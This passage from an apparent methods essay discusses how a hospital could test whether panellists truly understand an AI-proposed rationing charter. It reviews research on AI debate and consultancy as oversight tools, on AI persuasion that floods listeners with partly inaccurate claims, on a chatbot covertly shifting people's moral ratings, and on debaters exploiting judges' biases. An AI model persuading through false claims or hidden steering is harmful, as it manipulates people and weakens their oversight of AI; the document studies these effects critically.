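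The verdicts that panellists recorded before they saw the charter can help show whether their own moral views explain their response to an objection. Suppose the signed objection is that the charter passes over near-certain rescues. Panellists who had repeatedly chosen the patient with better odds have more reason to be troubled by it than those who had chosen the larger expected gain. If the two groups give up the charter at the same rate, their own moral views are probably not the reason.

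The revisions people propose can reveal more about their understanding than whether they give up the charter. After reading about the two 40-year-olds, a panellist might propose that the hospital ignore any shortening of life due to a long-term disability. Both patients would then score 32, and the hospital would need another way to choose between them. The amendment also conflicts with the charter's original reason, the equal worth of every year of life, because it counts 25 years that the first patient will not live. A panellist who notices this and offers a different reason, such as that people shouldn't lose out twice through the same misfortune, has shown a good deal of understanding. One who says only that the charter "should be fairer to disabled people" may understand just as much, but the testers will have to ask further questions to find out.

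### How persuasive an AI's attack can be

Testers need to know how many people an AI could talk out of a position regardless of the position's merits. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. The researchers instructed 19 language models to argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, using different strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was given no strategy. Reframing the issue to fit the listener's moral values did worse than giving no strategy.

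Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive often made them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 percent when the researchers told it to use information and 78 percent when they gave it other strategies. The models may have made false claims because they were making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

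In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) considers these results good news for human rationality, because evidence and argument persuaded people. If he is right, an endorser who abandons the charter after an AI's attack has probably responded to the content of the attack, which would be reassuring if people could tell good content from bad.

Later experiments suggest that people often can't persuade others as well as AI systems can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people who tried to change others' opinions in text conversations. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped to choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than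 the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human groups. These figures may be high for policy issues in general, because the debaters had picked positions they expected to argue persuasively.

The proportion of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up, so they could barely tell when they were being given false information. Inaccurate claims also predicted persuasion about as well as accurate ones. The researchers suggest that more claims might persuade because each adds a little, because people are more likely to hear one that appeals to them, or because people take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The last would be an indirect inference of the kind Goldman described.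 An endorser who changed her mind for that reason would be deferring to the critic, much as others defer to the proposer.

The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The debaters matched its persuasiveness only when the researchers limited it to a similar speed and length. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

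This is why the hospital limits each objection to 300 words and five claims. A full-strength objection gives its best reasons, and extra claims that nobody has time to check don't strengthen them. It is also why readers must be able to find the error in a planted objection using only the charter. If they needed outside facts, even careful readers might miss it.

Testers also have to decide whether to let endorsers talk with the critic. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to argue against Americans' views on immigration or on teachers expressing their social and political views in class. Some participants read a single generic message and others read one tailored to them. Two more groups had six-turn conversations in which the AI either argued directly or asked questions that encouraged people to find their own reasons to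 change their views. The effects averaged about 2.5 to 4 points, and the researchers found no evidence that tailoring or conversation added much.

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a gain of that size on the smaller effects in the American study would be only 1 to 2 points, and Argyle and colleagues say their study might not have reliably detected differences below about 1.5 points.

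A fixed text is still the better choice for the hospital, as it was for the wording test. It may be about a third less persuasive than a conversation, but opponents can sign it and testers can check every claim beforehand.

### Calibrating with a principle almost everyone holds

If an AI can persuade nearly half of a policy's opponents to support it, an AI's attack could lead a third of a charter's supporters to abandon it even if the charter has no unusual flaw. The testers can measure this effect by aiming the same attack at an *anchor principle*, which almost everyone holds for good reasons. For the hospital, it might be that doctors must not enrol patients in an experiment without their consent.

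The testers randomly assign half the endorsers to read an argument against the charter and the other half to read one against the anchor, the ban on secret experiments. The same AI writes both arguments, with the same instructions and the same limits on length and claims. Suppose 35 percent of the first half abandon the charter and 30 percent of the second half abandon the ban. With 156 people in each half, the 95 percent interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −5 to 15 points, so endorsers may be no more likely to abandon the charter than the ban.

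Even without this sampling error, the figures would reveal little. Let *g* be the proportion of well-grounded endorsers whom the attack dislodges, estimated from the anchor, and *b* the proportion of shallow endorsers whom it dislodges. If a proportion *s* of the charter's endorsers are shallow, the charter's total loss *L* is

*L* = *g*(1 − *s*) + *bs*, so *s* = (*L* − *g*) / (*b* − *g*).

Nobody knows *b*, but the testers can try several values. The table gives the resulting estimates of *s* when the charter loses 35 percent.

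| Shallow endorsers dislodged (*b*) | Shallow share if the anchor loses 30% | Shallow share if the anchor loses 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% | 32% |
| 60% | 17% | 55% |
| 40% | 50% | 86% |

A 35 percent loss for the charter is much stronger evidence of shallow endorsement when the anchor loses 4 percent than when it loses 30 percent. If the anchor loses 4 percent, at least about a third of the charter's endorsements are less well grounded than the anchor's, whatever the value of *b*. If the anchor loses 30 percent, the proportion of shallow endorsers could be anywhere from 7 to 50 percent, depending on *b*, which the testers can only guess.

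A 30 percent loss for a sound principle is high but plausible. In the inoculation replication, the average rating among students who had read nothing beforehand fell from 13.1 ("definitely true") to 10.9 ("probably true") after the attack. In the study by Tamura and colleagues, about a third of participants reversed a moral judgement after reading ChatGPT's counterargument.

When choosing the anchor, the testers should measure how many panellists accept it instead of assuming that they all do, because Fransen and colleagues found in a pilot study that none of McGuire's original truisms still met his threshold for near-universal belief.

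People may also give up a widely held principle under attack because they have never thought about it. McGuire chose truisms because people were unprepared to defend them. If the anchor is such a principle, a 30 percent loss would overstate *g* and make the charter look better than it is. The testers could reduce this error by estimating *g* only from people who, before the attack, could explain why consent matters and apply the principle to new cases. If 8 percent of this group gave up the anchor, at least 0.27/0.92, or 29 percent, of the charter's endorsements would count as shallow.

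The arguments against the charter may also be better than those against the anchor. The formula would then count people as shallow for abandoning the charter after learning that it passes over the man with the inherited condition, even if they had thought hard about everything they knew when they endorsed it. If the arguments against the anchor and the planted objections change few people's minds but the signed objections change many, the hospital network should look first for a fault in the charter.

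## Presenting rival values side by side

So far the testers have shown the panel one value system, the charter, and varied the context. A panellist who accepted the charter every time could have accepted a rival just as readily if the AI had proposed that instead. To find out how common this is, the testers need a second system that contradicts the first, and they need to compare what people accept after hearing one side with what they accept after hearing both.

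### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of passports, because each AI gains by pointing out problems with the other's answer.

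The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. They also concede that someone could believe debate works for telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

In a *consultancy*, a single AI argues for an assigned position to a judge, who can ask questions but hears no opponent. Researchers use it as a baseline for debate, usually assigning the consultant the right answer half the time. A panel that reads only an AI's defence of its own charter is in much the same situation as that judge.

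The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses the hope that after a debate, people will fully understand why an answer is correct and hardly need to defer to the model. The hospital can use the two formats to check whether panellists reach this understanding. In the original game, each AI chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. The hospital assigns the positions instead, because it wants to see how panellists respond to the best case for each.

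### Counting the people who would endorse either system

The rival in this example ranks patients by their chance of recovery. It contradicts the charter about the two patients from the first section, since it treats the 78-year-old with a 95 percent chance before the 25-year-old with a 20 percent chance. Every panellist reads a neutral summary of both rules and answers the same question at the end: which of the two should the hospital adopt? A computer assigns them at random to one of four groups, with these invented results:

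| What the panellists read after the summary | Choose the charter | Choose the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 52% | 48% |
| An AI arguing for the charter | 75% | 25% |
| An AI arguing for the rival | 30% | 70% |
| Two AIs, one arguing for each | 62% | 38% |

If the hospital had run only the second group, it would have reported that three-quarters of the panel endorse the charter. The third group shows how little this means. About 25 percent of people would turn the charter down after hearing only the case for it, and 30 percent would turn the rival down after hearing only the case for that. Even if these are entirely different people, they make up at most 55 percent of the panel. The rest would have endorsed whichever system they were shown:

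P(endorses either when it alone is argued) ≥ 0.75 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.45.

The true figure could be as high as 70 percent. So between 60 and 93 percent of the people in the second group who endorsed the charter would have endorsed its rival if the computer had put them in the third group.

This bound holds only if assignment is random and the groups are large enough, because the 75 percent from one group is used to estimate what the other group would have done. With 400 people in each group, sampling error alone makes the 45 uncertain by about 6 points either way. Panellists in different groups also must not confer, and they have to stay until the end, since the 75 percent would be too high if people who disliked the charter left before voting.

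The two systems must also be incompatible, and the question must make people choose between them. If the testers asked whether each rule was acceptable, someone could sensibly say yes to both, and the 45 percent would include people who had made no mistake.

Even with the right question, the 45 percent may not be deferring to the AI. A careful person who has heard good reasons on one side and none on the other may reasonably accept those reasons. But the hospital can't use their endorsement to judge which rule is better, because a different random assignment would have reversed it.

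A bound of zero is not reassuring either. If only 20 percent had chosen the rival when it was the only value argued for, the two figures would add up to less than 100 and the bound would be zero. A proposer allowed to choose the rival could get this result by choosing a weak one, so people who sincerely favour the rival should write it.

The fourth group heard both cases, and 62 percent chose the charter. Suppose that nobody would choose a rule because an AI had argued against it. Then 45 percent of people follow whichever side is argued, 30 percent choose the charter regardless and 25 percent choose the rival regardless. If the people with fixed choices also keep them during the debate, the 62 percent includes the 30 percent who always choose the charter, and the other 32 points come from the 45 percent who could go either way. About seven in ten of these people therefore chose the charter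 after hearing both sides, which is a more useful result for the hospital than the original 75 percent.

### What happens when the right answer is known

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to this design, but with factual claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks do. Judges first said whether they thought a claim was true, then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or a single copy that argued for an answer chosen at random. The researchers analysed 448 sessions in each format.

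Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The small average change with consultancy combines large shifts in both directions. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched in 74.7 percent of sessions when the consultant argued for the right one, but judges who started with the right answer kept it in only 49.3 percent of sessions when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

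The bound from the hospital example also applies here. The published figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84 percent of sessions when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. These rates add up to 147 percent, so in at least 47 percent of sessions the judge would apparently have accepted whichever answer the consultant defended. The margin of error is at least 8 points, and probably more because each judge took part in several sessions, but the invented 45 percent is still plausible.

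Of the judges with mainstream views who started with the right answer, about 60 percent gave it up after hearing only a consultant who argued for the wrong one, compared with 13 percent after a debate. Sceptical judges' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but this difference was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges who started and finished with the wrong answer became 20 points more confident in it with a consultant and 10 points more confident with a debate.

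Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects on which most people have weaker opinions, such as whether anyone has captured an image of a black hole. They analysed 507 decisions by human judges across five experiments, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy did not change it significantly (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

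The debate result supports what Rahman's team found, but less firmly than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group. Each question had two possible answers, so people who had guessed badly the first time would tend to move back towards 50 percent if they guessed again. No group answered twice without hearing arguments, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from guessing again. Final accuracy differed by 9 points between the two formats. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give that difference a margin of error of about 15 points.

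People testing a charter would particularly want to know whether reading a debate also helps people answer other questions. The researchers tested this with a separate group. For example, someone might read a debate about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and then answer a question about a supersonic accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent on the related question afterwards.

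The paper concludes that the benefit seems to transfer, but its data do not establish this. After correction for multiple tests, the comparison with chance had a *p*-value of 1.0, and the 95 percent interval of 49 to 67 percent includes chance. The paper also notes that the two debate groups ended with nearly the same accuracy. However, the interval for that difference runs from −15 to 13 points, so most of the benefit could disappear on a new question. As in the wording test, failing to detect a difference does not show that the groups are equal. The hospital therefore can't assume that a panellist who followed a debate about one pair of patients can judge another pair, and it has to give panellists held-out cases after the debate.

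When human judges discussed the debate with each other afterwards, their accuracy barely changed (63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after), so the hospital probably loses little by collecting answers privately. Debate made AI judges more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others, so a rehearsal with AI judges would be a poor guide to how the panel will react.

### Contested values have no answer key

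All these accuracy figures depend on somebody knowing the right answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's central assumption holds for statements that nobody can easily check. If 62 percent of a panel choose the charter after a debate and 75 percent after a consultancy, there is no answer key to show which group judged better. Carro and colleagues avoided subjective questions in their 2026 study partly for this reason, noting that a debate might change people's opinions on such questions without improving their judgement.

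This is a serious limitation, and I don't think anyone has fully overcome it. But testers can still measure several things that bear on the quality of a moral judgement.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes how honest debaters can narrow a dispute to a fact that the judge can look up. Much of the argument about the charter can be narrowed this way. Suppose the network faces 100 pairs of patients like the 25-year-old and the 78-year-old, with one dose for each pair. Under the charter, about 20 patients recover and gain 1,000 years of life in total, while under the rival about 95 recover and gain 760 years.

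After the debate, the testers can ask panellists for these four numbers and mark the answers. Facts can't settle the remaining question of whether 240 extra years of life are worth 75 fewer recoveries. A panellist who gets the numbers right and can say that this question remains at least knows what they are choosing between, but may still weigh the facts badly.

**Internal contradictions.** A judge can sometimes see that a position contradicts itself without knowing which moral view is right. The AI defending the rival might say in its first statement that age should never count, and then defend a tie-break that favours younger patients. Irving hopes that checking one statement against the next is easier than reasoning through the whole question. He gives the example of two AIs that each write a book, where a debater can win by pointing to one malicious argument buried in the other's 300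 pages. In a charter of 40 principles, it could point to two that conflict. (Arguments so long that nobody can find the flaw are a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

This works only if the AIs can't change their positions during the debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested a simple version in which two AI players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier that acted as judge. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the honest player won 89 percent of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74 percent when it didn't. The hospital should likewise have both AIs submit the full text of their rules, including every exception, before they start, though a system of rules can be consistent and still be bad.

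**Planted errors.** The testers can instruct one AI to make a false claim about the system it defends, without telling its opponent. The AI defending the charter might say that the charter never passes over a patient with more than a 90 percent chance of recovery. The 78-year-old is a counterexample. Suppose 25 percent of panellists recognise the claim as false when they hear only that AI, and 70 percent do when an opponent can reply. The opponent then makes a large difference, but without it most panellists miss an error in a rule they were about to endorse.

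Panellists might also reject any claim that somebody attacks, so in some sessions the opponent should confidently rebut a true claim with a mistaken argument. As with planted objections, the testers check whether panellists can tell sound rebuttals from mistaken ones, and they correct the errors afterwards. They also leave these panellists' votes out of the decision.

**Known biases.** Irving and colleagues suggest choosing a subject on which unaided judgement is prone to bias and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias. The hospital could describe pairs of patients who are identical except for their names. Neither rule allows a name to matter, so any preference is an error under both. The testers could also compare how much wording affects people's judgements after a debate and after a consultancy. These measures reveal particular faults in people's judgement, but a panel free of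 those faults could still weigh years against recoveries badly.

Direct studies of debate on moral questions are still at an early stage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners, with no human judges or accuracy scores. It tended to choose the same side of a question whichever model argued for it, with average agreement of about 85 percent in debates and 78 percent in consultancies.

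The researchers suspect that the judge's prior opinions played a substantial part in this. Another possibility is that one side had better arguments in many of the dilemmas. Either could also explain the choices of an equally consistent human panel, so the testers would need to know what the panellists thought beforehand and whether they could match each reason to the rule it supports.

The hospital can test this last ability directly. After the debate, panellists see a list of reasons and say whether each favours the charter, the rival or neither. "Every year of life counts equally" favours the charter, and "a near-certain rescue should not wait" favours the rival. "A public rule stops doctors from favouring their friends" supports having a rule at all, so it favours neither. A panellist who counts it for the side she voted for does not yet understand how the two values differ.

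### Making the debaters equal

A debate is a fair comparison of two value systems only if neither has the better advocate. The hospital can check this by having two AIs, X and Y, swap positions between sessions. In the invented results below, both panels choose the charter 62 percent of the time on average.

| | X defends the charter | Y defends the charter | Would follow X on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
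| First panel chooses the charter | 64% | 60% | At least 4% |
| Second panel chooses the charter | 84% | 40% | At least 44% |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as before. In the second panel, 84 percent side with X when it defends the charter and 60 percent do when it defends the rival, which adds up to 144. A tester who ran only the sessions where X defended the charter would have reported 84 percent support for the charter, even though much of that support was for X.

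Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but one may still argue more persuasively than the other. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured. If a model favours the charter, the copy that defends the charter will have an advantage in every session. Swapping the copies wouldn't reveal this, because they share the same leaning.

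The researchers' method of measuring these leanings would also work for the hospital. They asked each model the same question five times, then again in different words, and dropped questions on which any model's answer changed with the wording. The hospital could choose one model that consistently prefers the charter and another that consistently prefers the rival. Both models would argue for what they prefer in half the sessions and against it in the other half.

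Matching the texts for quality would not ensure that they are equally persuasive. When an AI compared arguments written by another model, it rated those that went against that model's own leaning as clearer and more relevant, even though the model won less often with them. It is unclear whether people would give similar ratings.

The order of speaking also needs attention. When one debater could read the other's latest statement before replying, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The hospital's AIs should therefore write their statements for each round without seeing each other's. The testers can then vary which statement comes first on the page.

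Debaters can also learn to exploit the biases of the people who judge them. The 2025 study found a hint of this, although its models had not been trained to do it. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. The hospital should tell its AIs nothing about the panellists and avoid models trained to win votes from similar panels.

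Swapping positions will not expose every bias. Suppose panellists are strongly moved by vivid stories about an old man who dies within reach of a cure. Whichever AI defends the rival value can tell such a story, so the rival benefits in every session and the two AIs look evenly matched. The testers can check for this bias by giving another group the same debate with the stories reduced to their facts and reasons. If the rival loses support, the testers still have to ask whether the story exploited a bias or helped people grasp what it means to be passed over.

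## Asking again after a delay

In most of the tests so far, panellists give their answers within hours of reading about the charter. Someone moved by a vivid story that day may feel differently two months later. Testers can therefore ask the same people again after a delay to see who still accepts the charter, on the assumption that insight lasts longer than momentary influence.

The *elaboration likelihood model*, an influential psychological theory that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, predicts something like this. On this theory, people who change their minds because of a surface cue, such as an attractive speaker, soon drift back, while people who have worked through the arguments keep their new opinion for longer. But the theory is about how hard people think, and someone can think hard about a one-sided or mistaken argument. They may then hold their new opinion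 for years without understanding the question any better.

### Running the test

1. On the first day, the testers record whether each panellist accepts the charter, how they judge a set of held-out cases and what reasons they give. They follow up the people who refuse the charter as well as those who accept it.
2. An untreated group reads only a neutral summary of the charter and answers the same questions. Its later answers measure *retest stability*, which is how often people give the same answer again when nobody has tried to change it.
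3. A computer assigns half of each group to return after two weeks and the other half after eight. If everyone came back twice, the first visit would give them practice for the second.
4. At the follow-up, panellists say whether they accept the charter and why, in their own words. They then derive its verdicts on new cases, which the testers score as in the comprehension check. This time they don't have the text in front of them, because rereading it would teach them the rule again. The cases cover only the main principles, since nobody could be expected to remember all 40.
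5. Panellists report whether they have read about the charter since, discussed it with anyone or asked an AI about it, and what the AI told them.

Step 5 matters because many panellists will use chatbots during the delay. If someone asked the proposer about the charter the night before the follow-up, their delay was effectively one day. The testers can report the results with and without such people, but shouldn't simply drop them, because they may be the ones who care most about the question.

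### An experiment in covert steering

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied influence that participants were not supposed to notice. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

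For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating factors, such as pressure from the situation. If the rating was below 5, it raised concerns, such as foreseeable harm. For the other four acts, a second chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight acts once more about two weeks later.

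The average rating of acts the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Among 26 people, the average rating of acts it had tried to make look worse rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Average ratings hardly changed after small talk.

Neither of the changes after the conversation was statistically significant, although the abstract describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks. The researchers also calculated how far people had moved in the intended direction, as a proportion of their first rating. This index rose from 0.087 to 0.158 for the steered acts, while the corresponding index for small talk rose from −0.020 to 0.030. The gap between them therefore grew very little, from 0.107 to 0.128.

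A more serious problem is that the first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next. When someone gives an 8, it is more likely to be above their usual rating than below it, so their next rating will tend to be closer to the middle (*regression to the mean*). The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so the index counts any regression as successful persuasion. High ratings would also tend to fall and low ones to rise after small talk, but these changes cancel out in the small-talk index.

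Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by comparing the steered acts with small-talk acts that had similar first ratings. During the conversation, ratings changed for the steered acts but not for the matched ones, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, high ratings fell in the small-talk condition but held steady for the steered acts, and they conclude that the persuasion lasted.

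I think this result points the other way. If the persuasion had lasted in full, regression should have lowered the steered ratings further too. Instead, they held steady while the others fell, so the gap between the two narrowed. (The conversation may already have led people to correct their unusually high first answers, but then part of the immediate effect was also regression.) To find out how much persuasion remained, the researchers would need to compare the change from first rating to follow-up for the steered acts with the same change for the matched acts, which they don't report.

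The evidence that participants were unaware of the steering is also weak, because nobody asked them. The researchers inferred it because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still find it no more convincing than one that talks about cats.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot had shifted these ratings slightly by the end of the conversation. Two weeks later there was no significant effect overall, although punishment ratings had risen for the acts it had tried to make look worse. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot targeted only judgements of immorality, which are distinct from judgements about punishment. Still, someone who had come to see why the manager's act was less wrong might also want a milder penalty. The hospital's follow-up includes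 new cases partly to find out whether a change of mind has spread to related judgements.

### How long persuasion lasts in other studies

The best case for the delay test comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about a fifth after GPT-4 gave them evidence against it, and was still as low two months later. A follow-up paper listed in Rand, Pennycook and Costello's *Human-AI dialogue research* found that such conversations also work when people think the AI is human. These results fit the idea that good evidence changes people's minds for longer, although evidence can refute a conspiracy theory's factual claims more directly than it can refute a rule for rationing.

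In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with voters before the 2024 US election. They contacted the voters again more than a month later and estimate that about a third of the effect persisted. This estimate is from a regression that predicts each person's change at the follow-up from their change right after the conversation, controlling for their first answer. Petrova (2025) repeated the figure for a wider audience in *AI can change political opinions*.

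That method could give a positive figure even if the AI had changed nobody's mind. Suppose two voters give the same first answer, but one gives a higher second answer. That voter probably has a slightly higher underlying opinion, and so will probably give a higher third answer too. If answers vary randomly around a fixed opinion, and any two answers correlate at *ρ* across people, the expected coefficient is

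*ρ* / (1 + *ρ*),

which is 0.47 when *ρ* = 0.9. The published coefficient for candidate preference was 0.34.

It is safer to compare the voters who heard the case for Harris with those who heard the case for Trump. At the follow-up, about 26 percent of the original difference in candidate preference remained, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers note that they had much less statistical power by then, so this doesn't show that the effect had disappeared.

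*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, followed people for longer. Some participants talked to GPT-3.5, which argued for a legal market in kidneys, while a control group wrote down their own views. Of the 632 participants, 350 answered again after 18 weeks. Those who had talked to the AI were 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, on a nine-point scale, and the control group had hardly changed. The abstract therefore reports that the change persisted.

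The difference between the two groups was no longer significant at seven or 18 weeks. At 18 weeks it was 0.36 points, and the published statistics imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 0.9. The AI's lasting effect may therefore have been zero, or as large as the initial rise of nearly 0.6 points.

The steepest decline was in the effects measured by the experiments that compared AI systems with elite debaters and other human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

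These results make it hard to choose an interval. Two weeks seems too short for persuasion to wear off, but with a much longer wait, more panellists drop out and those who remain have more time to forget what they understood. In Sheen's study, 71 percent of participants answered after seven weeks but only 55 percent after 18, so eight weeks is a reasonable compromise. The testers should also report a worst case that counts everyone who didn't return as having given up the charter. Lin and colleagues similarly assumed that people who dropped out had gone back to their original opinions.

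### How much people change on their own

Some panellists will change their answer even if nobody influences them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They repeated the questions about a week later, changing only the characters' names. Forty-nine percent of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. General principles may be no more stable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgements of dilemmas.

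Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also looked for signs that people had changed their minds for reasons. They assumed that such changes would generally last, and the delay test relies on the same assumption. But when 241 participants answered a third time, those who had already changed a rating were more likely to change it again. Nearly half the participants had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but those who said this had changed their minds made only about 17 percent of the first changes. People's reports of why they changed are not very reliable, but most of these changes seem to have been fluctuation.

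Suppose 14 percent of the hospital's panel would change their answer about the charter anyway, in equal numbers each way. Then 7 percent of the panel would give up the charter. Since 78 percent had accepted it, that is about 9 of every 100 endorsers. If 20 of every 100 endorsers give it up after eight weeks, nearly half of those 20 may have done so for no particular reason. The true rate of such changes could be higher over eight weeks than over one, so the hospital needs its own untreated group.

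### Does persistence indicate understanding?

The delay test works only if acceptance based on understanding lasts longer than acceptance based on persuasion alone. None of these studies compared the two. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a reflective conversation with an AI made people more intellectually humble, and that the effect was as large after two weeks as it was immediately afterwards. The paper plausibly interprets this as something deeper than a passing reaction. But Teng and colleagues also found changed ratings after two weeks, and their chatbot chose its side regardless of which was right.

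Suppose that after eight weeks 85 percent of the people who understood the charter still accept it, compared with 70 percent of those who were merely persuaded. As evidence of understanding, continued acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.70, or about 1.2. It would raise the probability that a panellist had understood the charter from 50 percent to about 55 percent. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the studies give little reason to expect a much larger gap.

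Giving up the charter is also ambiguous, because panellists may have forgotten good reasons for it or since heard better reasons against it. Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured disappeared, although most of the AI's claims were presumably accurate. Persistence alone therefore does not distinguish understanding from successful persuasion, so the testers also have to find out what panellists can still do.

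The next table gives invented results for 100 endorsers, all of whom return after eight weeks.

| After eight weeks | Can still derive the verdicts | Can't derive them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still accept the charter | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| No longer accept it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

A tester who asked only whether people still accepted the charter would report 80 percent acceptance. But 50 of those 80 people can no longer work out which patient should be treated first under the charter. These 50 may be deferring to the AI, or they may remember saying yes and want to be consistent.

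In this panel, 50 of the 58 people who can't use the charter still accept it (86 percent), compared with 30 of the 42 who can (71 percent). With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. The testers should still interview the 12 who can derive the verdicts but have given up the charter, because they know what they are rejecting and may have noticed a problem with it.

### Understanding that people have forgotten

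It may be unfair to hold the lost ability against the 50. People often work something out, accept it for good reasons and later remember only the conclusion. Goldman, who gave the earlier example of the guru, also describes a woman who read about the health benefits of broccoli in a reputable newspaper. She still believes in them but has forgotten where she read about them. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified, and the same could be true of a panellist who studied the charter carefully eight weeks ago.

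Research on AI persuasion suggests that people can keep a conclusion without remembering the argument for it. In Sheen's second study, people who remembered their conversation with the AI more vividly had changed their attitudes more, but accurate memory of the argument made no difference. Lin and colleagues found no significant link between remembering anything about the conversation and how much of the change persisted, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable link.

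But people can also keep a conclusion after forgetting a bad argument for it. Goldman considers a version of the story in which Sally read the same claim in an unreliable tabloid. She would feel just as sure today, but her belief would not be justified. The two cases differ in how she came to the belief, and the hospital has a record of that from the first day.

Suppose 28 of the 50 passed the comprehension check on the first day. Most of the 22 who failed probably had no understanding to forget, though a few may have failed by bad luck. The testers give the 28 a short reminder that states the rule and the reason for it, without worked cases, and then test them on new patients. Hermann Ebbinghaus used a similar idea in the 1880s, when he measured how much he retained of forgotten lists by how much faster he could relearn them.

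People might learn the rule from the reminder itself, so the testers also give it to newcomers who have never seen the charter. For a fair comparison, the newcomers should have passed a similar check on a different rule eight weeks earlier. If 21 of the 28 (75 percent) pass after the reminder, compared with 40 percent of the newcomers, the difference is 35 points. This means about 10 of the 28 passed because of what they learned the first time.

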